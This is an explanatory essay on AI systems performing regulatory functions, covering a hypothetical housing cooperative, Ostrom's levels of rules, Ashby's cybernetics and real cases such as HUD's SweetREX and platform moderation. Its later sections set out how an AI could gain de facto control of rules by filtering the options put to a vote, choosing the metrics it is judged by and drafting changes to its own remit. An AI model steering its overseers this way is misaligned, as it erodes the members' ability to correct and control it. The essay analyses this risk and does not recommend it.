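# AI Systems as Regulators of Groups of People and Machines, and the Risk That They Gain Control of the Rules

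## What does it mean for an AI system to regulate a group it belongs to?

Any group that lasts has rules, and somebody has to write them, check that members keep them, settle disputes and change whatever stops working. AI systems, meaning software that chooses among options by some method of its own, now do parts of this work. People may keep the recognised right to decide about their rules while an AI system comes to determine in practice what they decide. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from two older fields, cybernetics (the mid-twentieth-century study of steering and feedback) and the study of communities that manage shared resources without an outside ruler.

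In an imagined housing cooperative, forty households share rooftop solar panels and a battery. An AI system allocates the electricity among them each hour. It also proposes tariff rules (what each household pays, and how much it may draw at busy times), flags households that breach them and recommends penalties. The members' meeting votes on tariffs, an elected board of five imposes penalties, and a household that objects can appeal to the meeting. The cooperative's statutes determine who may vote and how members may amend the statutes. On paper, the AI system has the final say only over the hourly allocation.

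### Hybrid systems and self-governing systems

The cooperative is a hybrid system, a group whose members or working parts include both people and AI systems that act on one another. Each person or AI system in it is a component. This usage follows *Self-governing systems* (Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, 2025), which gives the similar example of an eco-village where residents set aims such as fair sharing, while AI components manage the flow of energy and water and recommend policy changes. Another example in the paper is a shared office where an energy-monitoring agent might turn off the lights and heating to meet its target, and the workers, who want to be warm and to see, might turn everything back on. The AI component in that office manages the conflict and is also a party to it. An AI system can belong to the group it regulates in the sense that the rules have to cover its own conduct too.

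A hybrid system need not govern itself. For Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, a self-governing system is a group of otherwise independent components that pursue shared and private interests under an overarching set of rules, which they have agreed among themselves and can change. They call these rules "social arrangements" and include everything from a convention to a contract or a law; "collective rules" is a plainer name for the same thing. If an outside authority takes all the decisions, the group is by definition not self-governing. For a self-governing system to last, they argue, its rules must provide:

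1. terms of voluntary membership, including exclusion and what the group expects of members;
2. structures and procedures for the group's ordinary business;
3. procedures for changing the rules while the system is running;
4. ways to deliberate, decide and then act together;
5. trustworthy gatekeepers for what the group records as known;
6. reliable monitoring, reporting of breaches and dispute resolution, with discipline that members can appeal;
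7. limits on what members may do by changing the rules, and rights that hold throughout;
8. a definite political form, including how the group deals with outside authorities.

The cooperative could satisfy most of this list with ordinary statutes, but the requirement of voluntary membership fits the AI system badly. A household joins by agreeing to the statutes and can leave, while the AI system does neither. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober treat AI as an agent but not a person, and they doubt that it has values beyond those its developers encoded. They also point out that a rule of automatic termination for non-compliance would not affect an AI system as it would a person. The agreement behind the rules therefore has to be among the forty households, though whether their consent would make an AI regulator legitimate is a further question. The threat of expulsion, which helps make households comply,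 also has no obvious counterpart for the software.

The definition also treats collective rules as breakable, unlike physical laws. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober think that such rules sometimes have to be broken, because a breach can show that a rule needs changing. If a controller cuts a flat's supply at its limit, nobody can break the limit, so the members have no breach to show them that it was set too low for, say, a household with a newborn.

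The paper is mainly about "the acquisition, exercise, transfer and release of power" in systems that contain both people and software. In the cooperative, the AI system acquires some decision-making power when the meeting installs it, and exercises that power with every allocation. Power would be transferred if the board let recommended penalties take effect unless somebody objected. Release is the hardest to picture, since the cooperative would need another way to make the allocations once it switched the system off. Another question in the paper is whether the AI works for the people inside the system or as a proxy for somebody outside it, such as its supplier. Forty trusting households could easily overlook this question.

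### Three levels of rules

"Making the rules" covers several jobs that differ greatly in importance. In *Governing the commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) studied communities that share fisheries, pastures and irrigation water, and separated three levels of rules. Operational rules govern day-to-day conduct, such as who may take how much and when, who monitors them, and what the penalties are for breaking the rules. Collective-choice rules govern how the group makes and changes its operational rules. Constitutional rules determine who is eligible to take part and how the group may make its collective-choice rules. A group changes the rules at one level by following rules at a deeper level, which stay fixed for the time being and are usually harder to change.

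Her framework applies to groups of any size, and *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* lists clubs, boardrooms and the family dinner table among the settings it fits. Solar power from a shared roof also resembles her cases in the way that mattered most to her, because when one flat uses a kilowatt-hour, the others can't use it.

Each separate task in governing by rules is a regulatory function. The cooperative's functions fall on Ostrom's levels as follows.

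| Regulatory function | What happens in the cooperative | Who has the right to decide | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying | The AI system allocates each hour's power under the current tariff | AI system | Operational |
| Monitoring | The AI system flags households that exceed their share | AI system flags, board judges | Operational |
| Enforcing | The AI system recommends a penalty | Board | Operational |
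| Proposing | The AI system drafts a new tariff | Any member may also draft one | Collective-choice |
| Choosing | Members vote on the draft | Members' meeting | Collective-choice |
| Judging disputes | A household appeals against a penalty | Members' meeting | Collective-choice |
| Revising | Members amend the statutes, including the AI system's remit | Members' meeting, under the statutes | Constitutional |

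The level of a rule depends on its effect, not on the document that contains it. A clause in a tariff schedule that allows the AI system to reset the tariff every month could look operational, but it would be constitutional because it would change who makes tariffs.

Ostrom also counted something as a working rule only if people actually use, monitor and enforce it, and most of the people whose choices it affects know that it exists. By that standard, a hidden weighting in the allocation software that favours flats with predictable habits is not a rule of the cooperative, even if it moves more power than any clause the members voted on. Households that don't know about the weighting cannot follow it, cite it or campaign to repeal it.

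In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) applies Ostrom's levels to populations of AI agents and concludes that people must retain authority over collective purposes and constraints, while the agents work out how to pursue those purposes. That would keep the cooperative's AI system mostly in the upper rows of the table. Törnberg cautions that human institutions depend on lasting identities and reputations, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, so whether rules that worked for irrigators will work for software is still an empirical question.

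### Regulator, regulated unit and feedback

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) calls for governance "in the cybernetic sense of the term" inside systems that mix people and AI agents. In that sense, a regulator is a component or body that observes a group and adjusts its rules or conditions to keep it within bounds. The regulated unit is whatever the regulator acts on. Feedback is information about results that returns to the regulator and changes its next action. When the AI system reads the forty households' meters tonight and changes tomorrow's allocation, the households are the regulated unit and the readings are the feedback.

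This amounts to self-government only if the AI system and the group's other members influence each other. *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a simulation of this. Software agents learned which of four sources to listen to: their own experience, experts, their acquaintances or the wider community. The model combined their opinions into one collective expression, and a regulator learned by trial and error which rule to choose in response. The agents gained influence over the regulator only when they learned to listen to the experts or the community. When each agent pursued its own short-term satisfaction, they split among the sources and did not gain that influence. No people took part, so the result is at most suggestive, but it is easy to see how the same thing could happen with forty households. If each complains about its own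 bill, a learning system has no common complaint to respond to.

A regulator may also have the wrong instructions. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, imagined an autopilot connected the wrong way round, so that it enlarges every deviation from course. Only a mechanism outside the control loop, which Ashby labelled alpha, can correct the fault, so the aircraft's control system counts as self-organising only if the "self" includes alpha. *The Ostroms on self-governance* (Lewis and Aligica, 2024) argues that this reasoning helped to shape Ostrom's three levels of rules, in which each higher level acts as alpha for the level below. Vincent Ostrom, Elinor Ostrom's husband and collaborator, had long conversations with Ashby at Stanford in 1955–56.

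In the cooperative, the members' meeting is alpha. Suppose the AI system raises the evening price whenever evening demand stays high, but people heat their homes in the evening whatever the price. Bills rise and consumption does not fall. Someone outside that loop has to notice and change the instruction. If the AI system also drafts the amendments to its own instructions and supplies the figures members use to judge its performance, the process for correcting the system depends on the system itself.

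### The law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety, which Ashby (1956) named in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, gives a fairly precise reason for handing such work to an AI system. We can represent regulation as a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response open to the regulator, and each cell is the resulting outcome. We assume that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a single fixed response never gives the same result for two different disturbances.

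Ashby's worked case has nine disturbances and three responses. The regulator can hold the outcome constant for three disturbances at best, by using each response once. At the fourth it must reuse a response, and because that column contains no repeats, a new outcome appears. Nine disturbances therefore leave at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes, however well the regulator plays. If V stands for variety measured in logarithms, the general form is

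V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

In the example, the disturbances have about 3.2 bits of variety and the responses have 1.6. Subtracting leaves a minimum of 1.6 bits, which is again three outcomes. Only more variety in the responses can lower that minimum.

A volunteer committee that can only send a reminder, raise the price or cut the supply is like Ashby's three-column regulator. Software that can set a separate figure for each flat every hour has far more columns. This is a real argument for delegation and will grow stronger as groups and their equipment become more complicated, but it supports less than it may appear to.

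The minimum variety of outcomes also falls, by log k, if a single response yields the same outcome for k different disturbances. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, calls this reduction buffering. A bigger battery buffers the cooperative against passing clouds and leaves the regulator less to do, so the members could sometimes buy storage instead of a more capable controller. The variety of responses can also be spread across several components. According to Lewis and Aligica, the Ostroms took Ashby's law as a reason to prefer many centres of decision, each fitting its own rules to its own circumstances, over a single large unit in charge. Households that trade their shares with neighbours also add responses. Ashby insisted that the law is a fact about how outcomes can be arranged in a table, and it is neutral between an AI system at the centre and forty people bargaining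 with each other.

The same arithmetic applies to the members' power over the AI system. A meeting that can only accept or reject a draft tariff has two responses. Rejection always leads back to the old tariff, so the no-repeats assumption fails in a way that helps the members, who can block every draft they dislike. But they cannot use those two responses to reach a third tariff that nobody has put before them.

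### What the Conant–Ashby theorem proves

People arguing about AI regulators often cite a second result from cybernetics, usually by quoting the paper's title. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) appeared to show that successful regulation requires an internal model of the thing regulated. If so, an AI system that kept the cooperative's power steady would have to contain a model of the cooperative's households, which might make the system easier to trust.

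In the proof, let S be the state of the system, R the regulator's response and Z the outcome they jointly determine. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter, is as low as possible. Suppose that in some state the regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome z₁ and sometimes to a different outcome z₂. Shifting probability towards whichever of the two is already more common overall would reduce the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce only one outcome in each state. If several responses give that outcome, choosing among them at random has no benefit, so the simplest optimal regulator always picks the same one in that state. Its response is then a function of the system's state, R = h(S), and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

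This result is much weaker than the paper's title. The paper concedes that a needlessly complex regulator can be equally successful without being a model. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online tutorial, observes that h may give the same response in every state, and few people would call a constant a model. The tutorial also repeats an example from an earlier primer by Daniel Scholten, in which a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F counts as a good regulator because it achieves very low entropy. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

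*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a replacement theorem that needs fewer assumptions. It defines an agent as a good regulator if there is some set of joint states of the agent and its environment, all within the desired bounds, that the two never leave once inside. An observer can then always interpret the agent as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. But those beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's interpretation. The desired bounds are too, because somebody has to decide which states count as good before "good regulator" means anything. Neither theorem therefore allows the members to infer from a steady supply that the AI system has an accurate model of their needs, let alone that it shares power fairly.

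In a side remark in their 1970 paper, Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that react to errors from regulators that sense the cause of an error and act before it occurs. A cow, for example, starts to generate heat when its skin senses a cold wind, before its blood cools. Only this anticipatory kind of regulation can be perfect, even in principle. To regulate the cooperative this way, the AI system needs weather forecasts, appliance data and perhaps the times when people come home. The better it regulates, the more information it is likely to hold that no board member has seen.

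### Formal authority and de facto control

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how such an imbalance affects authority. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They argue that real authority depends on how information is distributed, and that when a better-informed subordinate gains it, the superior who holds the right to decide loses control. Ostrom had similarly found in field research that working rules sometimes gave people de facto rights that contradicted the law. *De facto control* is the power to determine in practice what a group decides, whoever holds the formal authority. Software can have this power without having control as a goal. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) uses the same contrast between formal authority and control in practice when it describes eligibility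 models in welfare and insurance as "de facto adjudicators".

Suppose the cooperative's AI system reports that flat 12 exceeded its share on six evenings in January and recommends a month without the cheap rate. The board's five members are entitled to refuse, but they sign without looking at the meter readings because the system has usually been right. They would also have signed a written warning if the system had recommended one, or a penalty for flat 14 if it had flagged flat 14. The board then has formal authority over the penalty, but the AI system has de facto control of it. Now suppose one board member first checks the six evenings against the meter log, ready to drop the case if the figures are wrong. The figures are right and the board signs the same penalty, but this time it has both formal authority and de facto control. The minutes of the two meetings would be identical, so measuring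 de facto control requires more than counting approvals.

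## Which regulatory work do AI systems already do?

AI systems already perform most of the regulatory functions that the imagined cooperative gave its energy manager. US federal officials use them to propose repeals, draft rules and sort public comments. Social media platforms and ride-hailing companies let software enforce rules, often before any person has looked at the case. Someone has the right to overrule the system in nearly all of these uses, but it is usually much harder to find out whether anyone exercises that right.

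### Earlier proposals

The publisher Tim O'Reilly (2013) argued for such arrangements in the essay *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*. He wanted governments to regulate roughly as email providers filter spam. Governments would state the outcome they wanted, measure it in real time, let algorithms adjust to the data, and periodically check that the algorithms still worked. Laws would set goals, rights and limits, and officials would treat the detailed regulations under those laws as code that they constantly update. The periodic check would serve as Ashby's alpha, the mechanism outside the control loop.

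Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, described legal norms that contain a learning algorithm. One of their examples is an emissions standard for factories in which a system that learns by trial and error keeps recalculating the target as companies and their customers change their behaviour. People would still exercise judgment, but mostly in advance, when they chose the goal and the data, and the factories might never see that judgment. Cuéllar and Huq also worried that a legislature could use such norms to bind its successors, because the algorithm would keep adapting the law long after the majority that enacted it had gone.

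US agencies' rules are still ordinary text, but officials now use large language models (AI systems that generate text) to help write or delete them.

### Repealing rules at the US housing department

A US agency normally makes, changes or repeals a regulation by publishing a proposal, taking public comments, and then publishing a final rule with its reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out this process, lets courts strike down rules that an agency has not properly reasoned through.

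The best-documented attempt to automate these steps took place at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 2025. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk started, introduced a tool called SweetREX. It compares each section of a regulation with the statutes it is based on and recommends keeping the section or deleting all or part of it. It then drafts the repeal documents, groups public comments that make similar arguments, and drafts the final rule once staff have chosen which arguments to include.

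The guides and slides in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which a legal group obtained through freedom-of-information requests, describe the human reviewers' role in unusual detail. Reviewers worked in a spreadsheet with one row for each section, and the software read only what they typed in the yellow cells. Their instructions made deletion "the default case". A reviewer who wanted to keep a section that the tool had recommended deleting had to write three or four sentences on why it was essential, but deleting a section that the tool had recommended keeping took about one sentence. Agreeing to a deletion more or less ended the policy review of that section, while reviewers who agreed to keep a section then had to look for clauses inside it that could be deleted.

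The tool used nine criteria to make its recommendations. Some are legal questions, such as whether a regulation has a clear basis in the best reading of its statute. Others are about whether the regulation's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, or whether it impedes innovation. A model that answers the second kind of question is making a policy judgment, although the reviewer sees the answer listed in a spreadsheet like any other finding.

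On paper, the staff could overrule all of this. DOGE promises in its slides that agency teams "Make All The Decisions", and FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* also describes a process where attorneys would review the suggestions and agency staff would decide. The instructions make it a little less clear who decides, because whoever issued them would later go over the suggested changes with the reviewers, and attorneys would join only "at times".

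Some staff disagreed with the tool. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reports that one of them told the Washington Post it had misread the law in a couple of places and wrongly flagged a regulation's language as going beyond the statute. A HUD spokesperson told the Post that the department did not mean to replace the judgment of its staff. So at least one person checked the tool's work closely enough to catch errors, which the signing board in the cooperative did not do. Better models should make such misreadings rarer, but the question of who decides whether a lawful rule is worth keeping would remain.

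It is less clear how much effect the tool had. The Daily Beast reported in July 2025 that DOGE had used it to eliminate 1,083 HUD regulations. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* more cautiously describes decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks. TechSpot's version is more believable, because a decision can be to keep a section and a repeal requires a formal rulemaking. When FedScoop covered the documents in 2026, a source who knew them well could not tell whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. Still, 1,083 decisions in under two weeks is more than a hundred per working day.

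DOGE estimated in its slides that the tool would cut a lawyer's time on each regulatory section from 30 hours to 1.2: half an hour to draft the proposal, twelve minutes to analyse and answer 100,000 or more comments, and half an hour to draft the final rule. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the slides badly understated how long the work takes without the tool, since reviewing comments often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry. A lawyer can edit a draft in half an hour, but can hardly work out independently in that time whether the repeal is lawful. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, argues that a promise to keep a "human in the loop" demotes officials who ought to be in charge of the choice, and that even editing somebody else's draft tempts them to accept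 its framing.

### Drafting rules at other agencies

DOGE claimed in slides that the tool used at HUD also wrote "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. That is a developer's sales claim, and it leaves out how much the bureau's lawyers rewrote. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that the Treasury has reported its own tool, which identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the paperwork.

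The Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write new rules as well as to remove old ones. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the department intended to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said "We want good enough" and told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes to produce. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review within 30 days.

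Officials described a small role for humans. One attendee at a December 2025 demonstration for more than 100 employees recalled that the presenter put Gemini's share of the work at 80% to 90%, with staff doing the rest. Another came away thinking that the staff's job would be to proofread. The sample document Gemini produced at the demonstration looked like a proposed rule, but it seemed to lack the text that would enter the code of regulations. At a separate event, an official from the department's transit agency predicted that people would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

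The department's rule-writers and lawyers can reject or rewrite a Gemini draft, White House reviewers can send it back, and a court can strike down the finished rule. It is unclear whether anyone has done so. One staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, but the rule was unpublished at the time. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, so fewer people were left to challenge a draft.

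### Reading the public's comments

AI systems also process public comments for rule-makers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

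Much of this work is probably clerical, but an agency has to respond to every significant comment, and officials can't respond to an argument that the software filed under the wrong heading. They can open the original comments and overrule the sorting. However, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* notes that checking a summary of thousands of comments may mean reading them all again, in which case the tool saves no time. Ascher suggests running such tools on old rulemakings and comparing the results with what the agency's staff found, which would at least give an error rate.

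The Department of Education may have used AI both to review public comments and to respond to them. A student advocacy group believed it had, and sued the department in October 2025 to find out how far it had used AI in rulemaking (Skerry, 2026, *Don't Believe the Hype*). The lawsuit doesn't establish that the group was right, and Skerry's employer, Public Citizen, campaigns against AI in rulemaking. But the case does show that people outside an agency may have to go to court to learn whether a person or an AI read their comments.

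### Why outsiders cannot tell which rules AI drafted

Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of their uses of AI, but these describe kinds of use across a whole agency and don't show which rules AI was used for. They can also be incomplete. FedScoop found that HUD's inventory does not list SweetREX. Dooling points out in *Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (abstract on Legal Theory Blog, September 2026) that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can pass undetected. Someone who wants to challenge a rule because an agency misused AI therefore has no way of knowing which rules to challenge.

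Dooling adds that the public never knew which officials had written a rule. Courts usually presume that officials have done their duty, and this may have been tolerable while everyone could assume that an agency controlled its own drafting. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and she thinks AI removes it.

There are a few ways around the problem, but none is reliable. One is for members of the public to ask the agency. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a formal comment on a proposed federal employment rule that requested the prompts, the outputs and the checks staff had made on them. Ascher thinks the agency probably has to give a reasoned reply, but may not have to hand over everything.

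Freedom-of-information requests are another option, but HUD withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. HUD claimed that a privilege for internal deliberation covered prompts and "deliberative AI input". Some of the evidence may be gone before anyone can request it. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that, under recent National Archives guidance, officials who use AI for "personal convenience" need not follow the usual record-keeping rules. How much evidence is lost will depend largely on whether officials treat using AI for a first draft as personal convenience.

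If US agencies keep the drafts and prompts secret, nobody outside can compare what the model proposed with what the agency published. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of whether people overruled the model.

### The United Arab Emirates and Albania

Two governments outside the United States have announced bolder plans. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services in one database. An AI system would track the effects of laws and regularly suggest amendments. The government forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The country's rulers would still have to approve each law, so the AI system would have no formal authority over legislation. But it would propose revisions continuously, while the American tools run only when an official starts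 a project. The announcement describes a plan and is not evidence that an AI system has changed a law.

In September 2025 Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister that would gradually take over decisions on public tenders. Rama said this would rid tenders of corruption. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, which leaves the formal authority with a person. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight. Awarding contracts under existing procurement law means applying rules, so even if Diella did everything Rama promised, it would have less influence over the content of rules than a drafting tool at HUD.

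### Enforcing the rules of a platform

Software has gone furthest in enforcement, where it often acts before a person reviews the case. For example, TikTok reported that it removed about 211 million videos for breaking its rules in the first three months of 2025, and that automated systems removed about 184 million of them (87%). People at the company write the rules, but for most of the removed videos, an automated system both decided that a rule had been broken and removed the video.

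Users can appeal, and TikTok reinstated about 7.5 million videos in the same period, or about 3.6% of removals. This figure does not measure how often the software was wrong, because many users never appeal and the published total does not separate reversals made by people from those made by another automated check.

A rival company's estimate suggests that the true error rate could be much higher. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said that one or two of every ten removals it had made in the previous month might have been mistakes. It decided to focus its automated systems on illegal material and serious violations, and generally to wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. Meta's executives thus overruled an AI enforcer by changing its remit. Users could appeal individual removals but had no vote on the policy.

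### Managing workers

Employers use similar software to direct their staff. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, published in 2025, found that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%. Many of these tools are simple programs that few people would call AI, so the figures show how common the practice is but give little indication of how much the software decides.

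Uber's system does more regulatory work than most. It offers trips to drivers, sets fares, collects passengers' ratings and flags suspected fraud. A driver with a low rating or a fraud flag can lose access to the app, which Uber calls deactivation. The company handled about 3.5 billion trips, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025, too many for people to review anything but exceptions.

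Uber's staff may reverse a deactivation, and drivers can ask them to. The best evidence of how meaningful this review was comes from a lawsuit. Drivers from Britain and Portugal, whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that its employees had examined each case, and a Dutch court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. It thus took a court outside the company several years to overrule the system, and the ruling covered only a handful of drivers.

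TikTok's users and Uber's drivers did not agree on the rules among themselves and cannot vote to change them, so neither system is self-governing by Pitt, Mertzani and Ober's definition. The authority that the software exercises previously belonged to a company.

### How far up the levels of rules AI has reached

In Ostrom's terms, the platforms have handed operational work to AI systems. The American drafting tools take part in collective choice, because they propose changes to operational rules. No AI system in these cases has the right to decide who makes the rules.

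A few come near the constitutional level. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), DOGE also planned to use SweetREX to write new federal statutes, which can create an agency or take away its powers. A slide in the HUD documents uses the department's ethics rules, which restrict what its own employees may own, as an example of the model's input text. The Emirati plan covers legislation in general, which presumably includes laws about lawmaking. In all three cases, people would still have to adopt whatever the AI system proposed.

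To use these tools, people have also changed how they make rules. DOGE changed how HUD decides its operational rules by making deletion the default and asking for more reasons to keep a rule than to remove one. No AI system made that change, and HUD's staff did not vote on it.

| Case | What AI drafts | What AI decides | What AI enforces | Who may overrule it, and does anyone? | Constitutional rules? |
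|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUD, SweetREX | Repeals, final rules, groupings of comments | Nothing formally | Nothing | Staff and lawyers; some staff disagreed, with unknown results | No, though DOGE planned to draft statutes |
| US Transportation Department, Gemini | Proposed rules | Nothing formally | Nothing | Staff, White House reviewers, courts; unknown | No |
| CDC, comment analysis | Labels for comments | Which side a commenter is on | Nothing | Staff; unknown | No |
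| United Arab Emirates (plan) | Amendments to laws | Nothing formally | Nothing | Cabinet and rulers; unknown | Possibly, as proposals |
| Albania, Diella (plan) | Nothing | Public tenders, in stages | Nothing | Prime minister; unknown | No |
| TikTok moderation | Nothing | Whether most removed videos broke a rule | Removal | Company, on appeal; about 7.5 million videos reinstated in early 2025 | No |
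| Uber | Nothing | Trip offers and fares | Fraud flags that can lead to deactivation | Staff and courts; a Dutch court did in 2023 | No |

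## How could control of the rules pass to AI without a decision to hand it over?

In organizations from HUD to Uber, people still have the right to adopt, reject or change the rules. They could keep that right but still lose control of the rules through a series of small delegations that each seem sensible at the time. This could happen without anyone choosing the result and without the AI systems seeking power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that, across society as a whole, each transfer of a decision to an automated system may be reasonable, but together the transfers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise goals.

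Several writers have given parts of the argument. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Governing a large, fast or complex group takes more information and more decisions than its members can handle, so they delegate regulatory functions to an AI system.
2. Each delegated function leaves the AI system some discretion, for example over which options to present, what to measure and which breaches to pursue.
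3. This discretion changes outcomes, including the outcomes of the members' own votes.
4. As the members delegate more, they have fewer occasions to object and become less able to do so.
5. The AI system's discretion also affects the procedure for changing the rules, so the members can't rely on that procedure to undo the rest.

If all five premises hold for a group, the AI system gains de facto control of the group's rules while the members keep formal authority. If only premises 1 to 3 hold, the AI system influences the rules, but the members can still take that influence back.

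### Volume, speed and competition

The housing cooperative's AI system makes 960 allocations a day, one for each of forty flats every hour, or about 350,000 a year. No committee could do this by hand, so premise 1 is clearly true of the allocations. It is much less clearly true of the tariff, which the members might change once a year after an evening's discussion. The cooperative could delegate the allocations and keep setting the tariff itself, unless the rules had to change quickly or became too complicated to read.

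AI can increase the amount of text that people then need AI to process. In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober give an example in which students and job-seekers use language models to send more emails and applications, and professors and employers then use language models to summarise or filter them. If twenty households each had a chatbot write a ten-page objection to the new tariff, the board would probably ask the AI system to summarise the objections, even though the system had drafted the tariff.

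Competition is another reason to delegate. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose out to companies that cede control to AI, and that rival states face similar pressure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If those teams win through efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values even with a person involved at every stage.

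This pressure varies a lot. An army or a trading firm that decides slowly may not survive, but nobody in the cooperative will lose their home because the building next door has a better tariff.

### Restricted choice

Users of early text editors often complained of being "moded in", meaning the program set the mode of use and they could act only within it. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober see the same pattern when a computer sets the options and people can only choose among them.

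Suppose 24 of the 40 households would prefer a tariff with a small free allowance for every flat. The AI system generates 300 drafts, discards those it predicts would push evening demand over a limit, and sends the best three to the meeting. None of the three includes a free allowance, and the members approve one of them by 31 votes to 9. The vote is genuine, but the filter had already removed the kind of tariff that most households wanted.

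The statutes let any member draft a tariff, so the members could get around this restriction. But a volunteer's draft would compete with three polished ones, each with a forecast of every household's bill. The members also may not know that their choice is restricted, since the meeting never sees the other 297 drafts.

The filter matters only if it removes an option the members would have chosen. If they would have picked the same tariff from all 300 drafts, the filter only saved them an evening of reading.

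### Control of metrics and enforcement

Whoever chooses the metrics can influence a decision without changing the options. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober warn that if four things matter and a metric captures only two of them, people may control those two and neglect the others. Suppose the cooperative's AI system judges tariffs by peak demand and the number of complaints. A pensioner who stops heating the bedroom to save money lowers peak demand and may never complain, so the tariff looks good on both measures. If the members judge the AI system by the same measures, they will conclude that the tariff is working.

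They could find out otherwise by knocking on doors. According to Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, metrics can help a group govern itself only if its members can access and interpret them and are willing to act on them. They also say the metrics should be open to change.

Enforcement involves discretion too. Kulveit and colleagues note that officials use judgment even when they apply rigid laws, and that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. A neighbour who checked the meters might decide not to report a family with a sick child. When software monitors the meters, a single threshold determines how lenient the cooperative is with all forty households. The supplier may hold some of this discretion, since *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) attributes the most consequential power to whoever designs and configures the agents.

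### AI gains agency as people lose it

Pitt, Mertzani and Ober describe a process in which people stop treating an AI system as a tool and start to see it as a partner or even a stakeholder. Meanwhile, they can lose agency, especially if the system supervises or coordinates them and they regard it as more intelligent or of higher status. This depends on what people believe about the system, so even a mediocre one could have the effect.

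In the cooperative, the process might take five years. At first the AI system answers the tariff committee's questions. Then it writes the first draft of the tariff, and the committee meets less often because it has less to do. Eventually the committee dissolves, and the one member who understood the tariff moves away. The meeting can still reject a draft, but nobody present can explain what is wrong with it.

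*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes this as a causal chain for whole societies. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more. People lose the expertise and standing to contest decisions, and eventually keep little beyond their votes and formal authority. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if there are safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures follow from equations Sahoo chose, so the simulation shows that the account is coherent but is not a forecast.

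Premise 4 is also less certain than this chain suggests, because AI can help people object. The cooperative's system could show each household its bill under any tariff the household suggested, explain a clause in plain language, or turn a rough idea into a draft. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober favour this kind of use, where people and AI systems explore and refine alternative rules together. Whether people keep their skills probably depends on whether the system makes them do some of the thinking. Experiments on human reviewers offer some evidence on this question.

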